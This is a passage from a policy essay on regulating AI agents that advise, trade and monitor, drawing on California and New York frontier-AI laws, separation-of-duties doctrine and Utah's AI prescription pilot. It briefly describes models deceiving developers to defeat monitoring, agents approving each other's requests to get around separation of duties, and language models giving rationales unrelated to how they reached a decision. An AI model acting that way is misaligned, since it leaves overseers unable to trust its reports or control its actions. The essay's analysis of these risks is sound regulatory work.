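California and New York have since enacted laws that combine a model trigger with an entity trigger. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the California law, defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, uses the same two tests.

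New York's original bill defined a frontier model partly by the cost of computation, with a threshold of $100 million, or $5 million for a model produced by transferring knowledge from a frontier model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a new bill, proposed in late October, that would change the test again to cover companies based on what they spend, so that a well-funded company with no public product would also be covered.

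| Law or proposal | Test for the model | Test for the company |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, for large developers | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million in revenue last year, including affiliates |
| RAISE Act 2.0 (bill) | The company develops frontier models | More than $1 billion spent on developing them over three years |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | None; the research must aim at general-purpose AI | More than $1 billion spent on research last year, or planned for this year |

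The choice of test matters most for new companies. A start-up that had spent $400 million a year on frontier models for three years without selling anything would be outside the current class of large developers. The new bill would cover it, but Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample would do so only if the start-up planned to more than double its spending.

Both enacted laws keep the 10^26 figure that Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise, but they settle one of the measurement problems by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training run. California also requires its Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. The state's legislature noted that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and may then need another law.

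Most of the duties fall on the large developers. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of frontier models. The framework must cover the possibility that a model gets around oversight mechanisms. A developer must also report when a frontier model deceives it to defeat monitoring and so materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. These entity-based duties have some bearing on the monitor's role, but they concern how developers monitor their models, not how trades are monitored.

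The saver's losses would fall well below what either law addresses. A catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It would take the total loss of 20,000 accounts like hers to reach $1 billion. The incident must also involve help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control, so ordinary bad investment advice would not qualify. New York also excludes a fall in the value of equity, which may rule out a loss on her stock fund.

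### Duties to manage risk

An entity-based law still has to specify what the entity must do, and it is difficult to write a fixed list of precautions for software with thousands of uses. *Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) argues that this makes detailed, uniform requirements unworkable for AI that can perform many functions. For example, requiring a compliance officer to approve every action would be sensible for large trades but pointless for calendar entries.

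Coglianese and Crum also doubt two methods that are more flexible. A regulator could set a performance standard, such as a maximum rate of harmful errors, or could leave matters to the courts after something goes wrong. Both work only if someone can monitor the results and enforce the standard, which is hard when the same system produces so many kinds of result. They favour management-based regulation, in which each company has to study its own risks, plan how to control them and act on the plan. Food safety law, for example, requires a processor to work out where contamination could enter its plant and to control those points. They warn that this method needs a vigilant regulator with enough money and skilled staff.

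SB 53 and the RAISE Act largely take this form, because the developer writes the framework it must then obey. In New York, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The danger is that a company may promise little so that it can easily comply. Publication helps, since critics can compare companies' frameworks, but penalizing noncompliance does not strengthen a weak framework.

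For the retirement agent, a duty to manage risk could settle the conflict at 09:12, which separate rules on execution and monitoring left open. The firm could write the missing rule and require the agent to record its reason for each cancellation, so that a person can review the reasons at the end of the day. The duty would also give the firm a reason to ask how the agent learns of a changed plan, a question that doesn't belong to any one of the three roles.

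The report at 21:00 is a more difficult case. If the law requires only a plan, the firm could comply with one that lets the agent judge its own trades. An examiner who objected would need a standard for supervision from another source, such as FINRA's ban on supervising one's own activities. The 09:02 recommendation leaves a similar gap. The brokerage answers for it, but that doesn't establish how much the brokerage had to find out about the saver's finances, or whether it had to disclose the fee. Entity-based rules are good at identifying who is responsible, but they don't determine what counts as good advice, proper execution or an adequate check.

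### Which entity counts

Even entity-based rules may not make clear who is responsible. For the saver's agent, there are at least four candidates: the developer that trained the model, the brokerage that deployed it, the model itself, and the particular instance that handled her account. Other companies may supply the agent's memory or trading tools.

Current law puts the first two under different regimes. As Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains, a company that only uses, deploys or builds applications on someone else's model is not a frontier developer under the RAISE Act. The Act therefore doesn't cover the brokerage, though securities law does because of its registrations. The Act combines the revenue of companies under common control, which makes it harder to avoid the law by using a subsidiary. But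 a brokerage that only buys access to a model is not the developer's affiliate. The Act also expressly leaves a large developer free to argue that someone else was responsible for a harm.

Who should be held responsible depends on where the fault lay. If the brokerage never loaded the saver's new plan into the agent's memory, the brokerage is at fault. If the new plan was there and the model did not follow it, the developer may share the blame with the brokerage, which chose the model and gave it permission to trade. If another company's memory service kept returning an old copy of the plan, the brokerage and the developer may both have been unaware of it. An investigator needs records from all three to tell these cases apart.

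The model is a poor candidate for the responsible entity. It cannot pay a fine, and the same model may be working for hundreds of firms with different permissions. Holding the model responsible would also bring back the problem of deciding when an updated model becomes a new one. The instance is a better fit because it did the work, but it may exist for only one task, so a rule aimed at it would have to include some way of finding it again.

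Some researchers have therefore proposed identifying instances without making them responsible. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues (2024) suggest giving an instance an identifier linked to information about it, such as safety certifications or whom to contact if it malfunctions. They think the case for identifiers is strongest where a system can have a large effect, such as in financial transactions. An identifier on each of the saver's orders would let an investigator connect the 09:11 trades and the 09:12 cancellation to the same instance.

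New York instead requires large developers to register by 1 January 2027, when its law takes effect, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). They must disclose their names, addresses, contacts and major owners, and renew the filing at least every two years. The state will therefore know whom to call at each developer, but developers do not have to list the agents that other firms have built on their models.

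Identifiers do not establish how many agents there are, however. AI systems can copy themselves, split and merge, and what looks like one agent may be a group of instances running on several models. *How to Count AIs*, an article on liability by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, addresses this problem by distinguishing "thin" identification, which ties each AI action to a human principal, from "thick" identification, which sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals. Thin identification is enough to find the brokerage, but thick identification would matter if the law were meant to influence the behaviour of the AI systems themselves.

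How a law counts entities could change what the brokerage has to do. Suppose the brokerage replaces its one agent with three instances of the same model, one for each role. There are now three entities if the law counts instances, and the monitor looks independent of the executor, but there is still only one if the law counts models, developers or deployers. A regulator who counted instances would let the firm satisfy a rule on independent review by starting another copy of the model.

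The deployer is the best default for an agent like this one. It chose the permissions, it has the relationship with the saver, and it can switch the agent off. But its knowledge of how the model works is limited, so the developer should keep the duties that only a developer can perform, such as testing the model before release and disclosing known faults. The saver would then have one firm to complain to, and the brokerage could pursue the developer under their contract.

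### Entity rules on top of function rules

Adding entity-based duties to function-based ones fits the belt-and-braces approach of Borio and colleagues. For the retirement agent, the brokerage would have a duty to govern the agent as a whole, and the specific rules on advice, execution and supervision would still apply to each entry in the log. The RAISE Act already provides for this kind of overlap, since its duties add to those in any other law and do not replace them.

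The overlap takes money and staff time, and developers' experience with state laws gives some idea of how. California generally gives a frontier developer 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it, and New York gives 72 hours. The two states define these incidents almost identically, so one investigation could supply most of both reports, but the company must still meet two deadlines and deal with two offices. New York also charges large developers a share of its scheme's running costs.

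Each state can reduce the duplication by designating a federal standard for reporting incidents. A developer that meets that standard then satisfies the state's own reporting rule, though this does not extend to the published frameworks. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July, would go further by setting uniform national standards, with duties that vary by the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Narayan (2026) makes a more modest proposal in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggesting that states share confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators.

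Duplication between an entity rule and a function rule is harder to judge, because some of it is useful. If the brokerage has to disclose the bond fund's fee under its duty of loyalty, describing that disclosure in a risk plan adds little. But two checks can catch different mistakes when the advice rules make the brokerage check the saver's plan and the entity rule makes it check how all its agents receive changes to clients' plans. A regulator could reduce the duplicate paperwork by accepting one set of records for both rules.

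Small firms would find the extra work hardest, because they would spread the cost of a risk plan over fewer accounts. California and New York reserve the heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A similar exemption for small deployers would be risky, because a brokerage with few staff may have the strongest reasons to let one agent advise, trade and review the trades.

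## Keeping the roles in separate hands

Rules that follow the function and rules that follow the entity would both let the brokerage keep its single agent, provided it met the right duties. A separation rule would forbid that arrangement and require one party to recommend the saver's trades, another to place them and a third to check them. *Parallax* (2026), a proposal for securing AI agents, argues that agents that think must never act, because an agent's actions have to stay safe even when its reasoning has gone wrong.

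Supporters of separation argue that one party may be unable to perform all three roles because the duties conflict, and that even where the duties are compatible, nobody should judge their own work.

### Duties that conflict

An advisor has to consider whether a step is wise, but that question may fall outside an executor's role. In 2018, criminals tricked Fiona Philipp and her husband into sending £700,000 from her Barclays account to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. She argued that the bank should have refused to pay if it had reasonable grounds to think she was being defrauded. The UK Supreme Court disagreed in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023). It held that, unless the bank and the customer have agreed otherwise, the bank must carry out a clear instruction promptly and need not concern itself with the "wisdom or risks" of the payment. Barclays would have breached its duty by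 refusing to pay.

Suppose the saver panics after a bad week and tells her agent to sell everything. As her advisor, the agent should explain why she may regret it, but as her executor, it must sell. It can do both by warning her and then selling, so this conflict is fairly mild. The conflict becomes serious if the agent delays the sale to keep arguing, because she then loses control of her own money.

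Agency law is stricter when an agent has an interest on the other side of a deal. The American Law Institute's Restatement bars an agent from dealing with its principal as an adverse party or on behalf of one. If the brokerage filled the 10:05 order with bond fund shares it already owned, it would profit from charging her a high price, even though its advice was supposed to protect her from overpaying.

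Execution and monitoring conflict more sharply. In September 2006 Jayesh Shah told HSBC's private bank in London to send about $28.8 million to another bank. HSBC suspected money laundering, so it reported him to the UK's Serious Organised Crime Agency and waited for consent, which came 12 days after his instruction. Meanwhile it held up a payment of $7,282.50 to a former employee, who reported Shah to the police in Zimbabwe. Shah said the authorities there then seized his investments, and he sued HSBC for more than $300 million. The Court of Appeal, in *Shah & Anor v HSBC Private Bank (UK) Ltd* (2010), said the law had put banks in "a most unenviable position". A bank risked prosecution if it kept a suspicion to itself or paid without consent, and a lawsuit if it did not pay. Suspicion required only a "more than fanciful" possibility, so innocent customers could easily be affected.

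In the same case, the duty to inform a client conflicted with the duty to monitor him. Shah wanted to know why his money was stuck, and the Court of Appeal thought that HSBC, as his agent, arguably had to tell him at some point. But telling a customer about a report was a crime, known as tipping off, if it was likely to prejudice an investigation. At trial, the High Court ruled for the bank. Macfarlanes' *Suspicious minds* (2012), a law firm's briefing, explains that the court implied a term into the contract that allowed the bank to refuse a payment it suspected. According to LCCSA's summary of *Shah v HSBC Private Bank (UK) Ltd* (2012), the court also held that HSBC did not have to give Shah details of its report, and had to withhold them where disclosure might tip him off.

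An advisor in the bank's position would have had to advise Shah about his money while hiding the most important fact about it.

### When consent is enough

Agency law lets the principal consent to some of these conflicts. Under the Restatement, consent excuses otherwise disloyal conduct if the agent acts in good faith, deals fairly and discloses every fact that would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. An agent acting for both sides of a deal owes these same duties to each side. DeMott and Tan (2025) stress in *An Overview of Agency Doctrine* that consent must also concern a specific transaction or a predictable type of transaction.

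The saver could therefore agree to buy the brokerage's own bond fund shares if she knew whose they were and what the firm stood to gain. A line in her sign-up form letting the agent act "in any capacity" would probably be too vague.

Shah's consent could not have helped HSBC. The bank owed the state a duty to report, so Shah could not waive it, and asking him would have tipped him off. The saver may agree to let the agent review its own trades, but her consent does not make the 21:00 report more reliable. The case for forbidding one party to combine roles is therefore much stronger when one of those roles is monitoring than when the party only advises and executes.

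### From bookkeeping to computing

The objection to judging one's own work comes from bookkeeping and predates these cases. A cashier who also keeps the ledger can take $500 and alter the ledger to match. If somebody else keeps the ledger, the cashier needs an accomplice. Dividing the work also catches honest mistakes, since a second person may not share the misunderstanding that caused them.

Computer scientists had adopted the idea by 1975, when Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included it among their design principles for protecting information. They described a lock that needs two keys, so that no single accident or breach of trust can open it. In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney built the idea into a model of data integrity, which means protection against improper changes. Military computer security was mainly about secrecy, but Clark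 and Wilson argued that businesses usually care more about who can change a file than about who can read it.

In Clark and Wilson's model, users can change important data only through approved programs, which keep the data consistent much as double-entry bookkeeping keeps accounts in balance. The system also records which user may run which program on which data, so a company can divide a sensitive job among several people. For a purchase, one employee might order the goods, another record the delivery and another authorise payment. Anyone who certifies a program as sound may not run it. Clark and Wilson knew that employees could defeat these controls by conspiring, so they suggested choosing people for a task at random so that conspirators could not count on working together.

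The paper prompted a three-day meeting that October, described in the *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* from NIST, the US standards agency. The principle proved hard to put into precise rules. Nash and Poland, two security specialists, later examined a widely used commercial product that protected financial transactions. They judged its separation of duties sensible, but it satisfied neither the US government's security criteria nor Clark and Wilson's rules. They also described a real business that needed "dynamic" separation, in which one person may fill several roles but not on the same transaction. Under such a rule, an agent could advise one saver and check another saver's trades.

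Separation of duties is now control AC-5 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards for US federal agencies and others. An organisation must document which duties need to be split between different people and set access permissions to match. The aim, according to NIST, is to reduce the risk of "malevolent activity without collusion". For example, the staff who control access should not also run the audit functions.

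AC-5 lets the organisation choose which duties to separate, so it does not in itself stop one agent from advising, acting and monitoring. Its wording also fits agents poorly because it refers to individuals and roles, whereas the next control in the catalogue, which limits permissions to what a task requires, expressly covers "processes acting on behalf of users". An organisation might comply with AC-5 as written by separating its employees' duties, even if all those employees handed their work to the same agent.

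### Four kinds of separation

Two roles can be separate in several respects, and the law in Shah's case used four of them at once.

| Separation by | In Shah's case | For the retirement agent |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Staff reported a suspicion to a nominated officer at the bank, who decided whether to tell the agency | A compliance officer writes the 21:00 report |
| Organisation | An outside agency could refuse consent to the payment | Another company reviews the trades |
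| Time | The agency had seven working days to object, and an objection could hold the payment for 31 more days | Large trades wait an hour, so that someone can object |
| Information | The customer could not learn of the report while that might harm an investigation | The monitor reads the saver's own file and not the agent's memory |

Parliament let banks both make payments and report suspicious ones, but divided the decisions within each bank. In *Shah & Anor v HSBC Private Bank (UK) Ltd* (2012), the High Court noted that a nominated officer who hears of a colleague's suspicion may or may not come to share it. Because the officer is free to disagree, they provide a second check rather than just passing the suspicion on.

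The scheme also assumed human involvement. Shah had argued that a suspicion generated automatically by a computer program would not count. The Court of Appeal conceded that the point was less clear in theory, but found it "almost impossible to suppose" that a report could reach the authorities without any human input. If an AI monitor filed its own reports, they could easily reach the authorities that way.

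The most important kind of separation depends on the fault. A compliance officer who checked the trades against the agent's memory would miss the saver's new plan, even though she is a different person. The agent might notice the new plan if somebody gave it the saver's current file. Catching a dishonest cashier takes a second person, because a better file would not help. Waiting achieves little by itself, but it gives someone else the chance to step in. Placing the monitor in a separate organisation protects it from pressure by colleagues, and the rules on outside auditors in finance are based on this kind of separation.

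### What separation costs

Delay is the most obvious drawback. Shah claimed that a three-day hold on a small payment was the main cause of an enormous loss. The High Court accepted that the reporting law "makes inroads" into a bank's duty to its customer, and regarded this as a drawback Parliament had chosen to accept. For the saver, delay could let the overpriced order at 09:12 go through.

Context also gets lost when the roles are separate. Suppose a separate executor receives only the instruction to buy $10,000 of the bond fund, without the advisor's assumption that the price would be normal. It buys the full amount at 2% above the normal price, which costs her about $200. A separate monitor who sees a cancelled order followed by an identical one an hour later may report a good decision as an error. The brokerage can pass along more of the reasoning, but a monitor who reads the executor's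 explanation first is more likely to accept it.

An independent monitor may also learn too little to be useful. Company boards face this problem because they both advise chief executives and monitor them. *Biased Boards* (2024), a theoretical model, finds that shareholders who want a chief executive to communicate with the board typically choose a friendly board. It predicts friendlier boards where the chief executive starts out knowing much more than the directors. If the model is right, shareholders sometimes do better by giving up some of the board's independence to get information. This may not fully apply to software, because a deployer can give a monitor access to an agent's records, whereas a chief executive can withhold information.

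Separate checks also block some legitimate work. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a system in which one component drafts an action, a gate with fixed rules approves or refuses it, another component carries it out and an auditor reviews the record. The full system refused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks, or about 11%. A brokerage that refused one in nine proper requests would soon get complaints from clients. However, the sample is small and comes from a single computer, so the rate elsewhere could be quite different.

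These costs reduce the savings that made using one agent attractive. A small brokerage might have to either pay for a separate monitor or not offer the service.

### Agents that approve one another

The obvious way to reduce the burden is to give each role to a different agent, but separating duties among agents raises a difficulty that Clark and Wilson did not face. According to an industry analysis cited by Jing, a person cannot approve her own request, but agents can approve theirs by routing them through one another. The log would show two names even though the system had, in effect, approved its own request.

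In their field-wide agenda, *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that giving an action and its review to separate AI agents provides weaker security than giving them to separate people. Requiring a second person's approval works because the reviewer brings different knowledge and makes fairly different mistakes. Agents trained on similar data are likely to share blind spots, and the same misleading input may fool them both, so the check can fail even if the agents do not conspire.

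In a hypothetical example, an executor gets one trade in 100 wrong. If an independent reviewer misses a tenth of those errors, one trade in 1,000 goes through with an error. If a reviewer misses all of them, the review has no effect and the rate stays at one in 100.

The agenda draws on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. Its warning about agents is based on expert judgement, not an experiment. The reasoning is sound, but it doesn't establish how often two agents make the same mistake, which could vary a great deal with the models and the task.

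Gekker and colleagues recommend against relying on agents to review other agents as a main safeguard. They think human review, limits built into hardware, or formal verification (mathematical proof that a system has a given property) would provide more independence. But they warn that people who have to approve large numbers of actions they did not start will get tired and approve them without much thought. Replacing every AI reviewer with a person could therefore result in approvals that involve little actual checking.

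Defenders of separation can reply that two agents need not be near-copies. The brokerage could use a monitor from another developer, give it the saver's own file, and put a person or a fixed rule at one point that no agent can bypass. Jing's gate is such a rule. It gives the same result for a given action and policy, whichever model proposed the action. Each approval covers one exact action and works only once, so an agent could not get approval for a $5,000 order and use it for a $50,000 one. *L3M* (2026), a software framework for agents, reserves some approvals for humans and lets an agent grant permissions to agents it has created but never to itself.

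This reply is promising, but part of it remains open because Jing's test did not consider agents that collude. Fixed rules also cover only what somebody can specify in advance. A rule can check that the agent's orders total no more than the $10,000 the saver approved, but not that the bond fund suits her. That judgement has to come from a person with enough time to look properly, or from another model whose mistakes differ from the agent's.

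## Can the roles be told apart? The record in medicine

Regulators can apply a function-based rule or a separation rule only if they can tell where one function ends and the next begins. Since 2016, US law has drawn such a line for medical software, between software that advises a clinician and software that counts as a medical device. Medicine also has a long-standing entity rule, the doctor's licence, and Taiwan and South Korea have tried separating roles by law.

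### When software only advises

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and the legal definition of a device can cover software intended for diagnosis or treatment. In December 2016 Congress excluded some software from that definition through section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on this exclusion, which applies only to software that meets four criteria.

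According to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, the first criterion excludes software intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor. A program that reads a chest X-ray fails this criterion, but one that reads the radiologist's written report on the X-ray can pass.

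Under the second criterion, the software must display, analyse or print medical information. CITI Program, which trains researchers, says this includes patient data and trusted clinical references.

The third criterion requires the software to support or advise a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition. Software that advises patients or their carers generally remains a device. Whether software that lists treatments is exempt can therefore depend on whether it shows the list to a doctor or a patient.

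The fourth criterion does the most to define advice. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) quotes it in full. The software must be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient. Suppose a program recommends a lower dose for someone with weak kidneys. The doctor can check the recommendation in a minute if the program shows the test result, the guideline's cut-off and the calculation. If it shows only "reduce dose, 94% confidence", she can accept or refuse the recommendation but cannot review its basis. The FDA's 2022 guidance advised developers to describe the software's logic and data in plain language, report how it performed in testing, and point out missing patient information.

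This criterion depends on what the developer intends and makes possible, so a program can meet it even if doctors seldom look at its reasons. Language models add another difficulty because they can write a convincing rationale that had little to do with how they reached a recommendation, and the doctor can't tell. This may matter less when the reasons are sound, since the advice is then good however the model reached it. It is a bigger problem when the rationale leaves out something that influenced the model, because the doctor won't know to check it.

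### How the FDA moved the line

The current guidance replaced the 2022 version on 6 January 2026. According to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*, it keeps the four criteria but introduces "enforcement discretion" for software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. In 2022 the agency had treated a list of options as decision support, and one specific treatment as a directive that made the software a device. *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, by the consultancy Hardian Health, describes the change as a relaxed reading of the third criterion and notes that the FDA also added examples.

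The change makes clinical sense, because nobody benefits when a developer adds poor options to a list so that it counts as advice. But the software now helps determine whether only one option is appropriate, and overconfident software will too often conclude that only one is.

Critics of the 2022 guidance, including the senator who now chairs the Senate health committee, had argued that it imposed conditions with little basis in the statute. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call it unusual for the FDA to make changes like those in the new version without asking for public comment. They also note that the new guidance doesn't specifically mention AI, although the FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI innovation.

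Enforcement discretion does not change the legal definition of a device. A program that gives one recommendation may still be a device, even if the FDA has chosen not to enforce its requirements, and a later commissioner could change that choice without Congress. So the line is workable because developers can design a product to fall on one side of it, but the FDA can move it from one year to the next even if the software stays the same.

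### Products with several functions

Many products combine exempt functions with regulated ones. The FDA's guidance *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020) treats each distinct purpose of a product as a function. The agency reviews the device functions and does not regulate the exempt ones as devices, but it may assess how an exempt function affects a device function.

The developer first considers whether the other function could change the safety or performance of the device function. If it could do harm, the developer includes that risk in its analysis and shows the FDA how it controls it. If it could help and the developer wants to advertise the benefit, the developer needs evidence for that too. For example, a tablet might sound an alarm when a patient's heart rhythm becomes dangerous and also send appointment reminders. The FDA is concerned with whether the reminders could slow the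 tablet and delay the alarm, not with whether they are correct.

The FDA encourages developers to keep functions separate in the design, because functions that share data, code or computing power are harder to assess. An AI agent is close to the worst case by that standard, because its roles share a model and a memory, with no internal boundary for a reviewer to inspect.

Even so, the FDA's policy handles combined functions better than most function-based rules. The EU's AI Act can classify linked components as one system, but the FDA also considers how a fault in one function spreads to another. The policy's main weakness is that it assesses effects in only one direction. A reviewer can ask whether bad advice would impair the alarm, but can't use the policy to review the advice itself.

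### One licence for everything a doctor does

A doctor often recommends a drug, prescribes it and checks how the patient responds, and the law allows her to do all three. Her licence covers her professional conduct as a whole, so a state board that finds she falsified her records can stop her from prescribing, even if every prescription was sound. The board rarely has to decide whether a particular phone call was advice or treatment, because she is responsible for it either way.

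The FDA's line depends on this entity rule. Under the third criterion, software is exempt from regulation only if a health care professional receives its advice, and her licence makes her answerable for how she uses that advice. If the software acts without her, the exemption loses its justification and nobody's licence covers the decision. A presentation on the State of Utah's public-notice site describes the resulting gap as a lack of regulatory categories for systems that behave like supervised or semi-autonomous practitioners.

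### Utah's prescription-renewal pilot

In January 2026, Utah began testing one way to fill the gap: an AI system, run by the health technology company Doctronic, that renews existing prescriptions. State and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its own requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

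The signed contract is public as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The system compares the photograph with pharmacy records from the Surescripts network. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in her health, and applies clinical guidelines. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or pass the case to a doctor. It may not start a patient on a drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances, and it can renew only the roughly 190 drugs on an approved list.

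Human review becomes lighter in three phases.

| Phase | Doctors' review under the contract | The AI's role |
|---|---|---|
| One: first 250 patients | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | Advisor |
| Two: next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, after the AI has issued it | Executor |
| Three: all later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases | Executor, and monitor of most of its own work |

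The third phase gives Doctronic's software all three roles. Under the contract, a language model would review every patient conversation, and the company's own monitoring system would look for bad recommendations and dangerous drug interactions. At least 90% of renewals could then go through without a doctor's review. Pharmacists would remain the one outside check, since they can see that a renewal came from an AI system and may refer it to a doctor.

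The contract also suspends part of the entity rule. The state agrees not to take action against Doctronic for unlawful conduct when its AI authorises renewals within the contract's terms. The licensing authority has also agreed not to discipline a clinician whose only part in a renewal is to be the named prescriber. Patients can still sue.

### Results so far

Doctronic's results for the first five months are encouraging but limited. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one doctor found the renewal appropriate. The AI referred the cases it declined to renew, and doctors thought 69% of these referrals were right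 and 31% were too cautious.

At those rates, 1,000 requests would produce 720 recommended renewals. The first doctor would question about 65 of them, and about 22 would satisfy neither doctor. Another 87 patients would wait for a doctor unnecessarily, in the reviewer's opinion.

The 97% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Second doctors saw only the renewals that a first doctor had questioned, so their opinions could only raise the agreement rate. The reviewers also worked with Doctronic, and the sample was small. The state has started an independent review.

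The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's earlier update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, covers about the first three months. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit, but the state judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The state did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

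All of this comes from the pilot's first phase. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that the pilot was still in that phase in November, with a licensed practitioner authorising every request. Utah has therefore tested an AI advisor but not yet an AI prescriber. It is unclear how many cases will be reviewed in the second phase. Fierce Healthcare says the company will sample 10% of them, while the contract requires doctors to review them all.

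### Objections to the pilot

In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately. It argued that each refill requires a clinical decision about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without assessment may stay on poor treatments for months or years. It also complained that it learned of the agreement only after the system went live. Public Citizen, a consumer group, agreed in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that renewal is not a low-risk administrative task.

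The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials pointed out that a doctor was reviewing every renewal and that the company had to show consistent safety before moving to the next phase. This is a good answer for the first phase, but it barely addresses the later ones, where the review that made the pilot safe would come after the prescription or not at all.

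Critics also objected that the pilot doesn't require the AI to see a patient's full health record. Surescripts shows which drugs pharmacies dispensed, but not a recent kidney test or a specialist's warning. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) concedes that such information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers. But it argues that many ordinary renewals rest on equally limited information, and that Utah already lets pharmacists give some emergency refills without the prescriber's approval. Requiring the full record would also exclude people with no regular doctor, who by one estimate make up 22% of the state's adults. The office recommended encouraging patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and recording why any patients refuse.

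Part of that argument depends on the drug list, which, according to the memo, already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the memo also proposes removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list and requiring up-to-date laboratory values for continued renewals of three drugs that prevent clots. The list was evidently less strict than the argument required.

The memo is firmer about liability. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewal decisions, reasoning that Doctronic was in practice exercising clinical judgement and so should bear a provider's liability.

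In October, Utah added pilots for prescription refills, pelvic floor therapy and first prescriptions for acne (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). Starting a drug is a larger step than renewing one, because no clinician has already chosen it for that patient. The acne system, from Nolla Health, has three stages of physician review (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). The new pilots also have outside evaluators (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026), which should make their results easier to trust.

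### Should a licence cover the AI or the task?

A pilot is temporary, so legislators have to decide what should replace it. The Cicero Institute, a policy group, proposes making AI a new type of licensed provider. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes the September version of the institute's model bill. A company would receive a provisional licence for two years, and a full one once its AI performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". If the state failed to decide within 90 days, the company would get the provisional licence automatically, based on its own sworn statement. Any rule that materially restricted what the AI could do would need approval from two-thirds of an advisory board.

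The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) defends that voting requirement as a protection against "professional turf wars". It compares AI with nurse practitioners, who also gained their place in medicine through supervised practice. But a nurse practitioner's licence binds the person who makes the decision, while the licence under the model bill would bind a company. The doctor the company named as medical director would not be automatically liable for what the AI produced. Versions of the bill introduced in Idaho and Iowa this year did not pass. ALEC, an organisation of state legislators, has posted a similar draft, the *Clinical AI Services Act*, for its members to debate.

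The American Medical Association (AMA) prefers to authorise AI systems for specific tasks. Its October framework uses the word "licensure" but defines it as permission for an AI system "to operate in a defined clinical capacity", not a licence to practise medicine. An AI system could then be permitted only to renew blood-pressure prescriptions. Some doctors want the AMA to go further. The American Medical Association's *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026), a proposal submitted in March, calls for model laws against using AI in place of a physician to prescribe and against independent licences for AI "providers".

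A bill introduced in Congress in January 2025 would let an AI system qualify as a prescriber if both the state authorised it and the FDA approved it, according to ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025).

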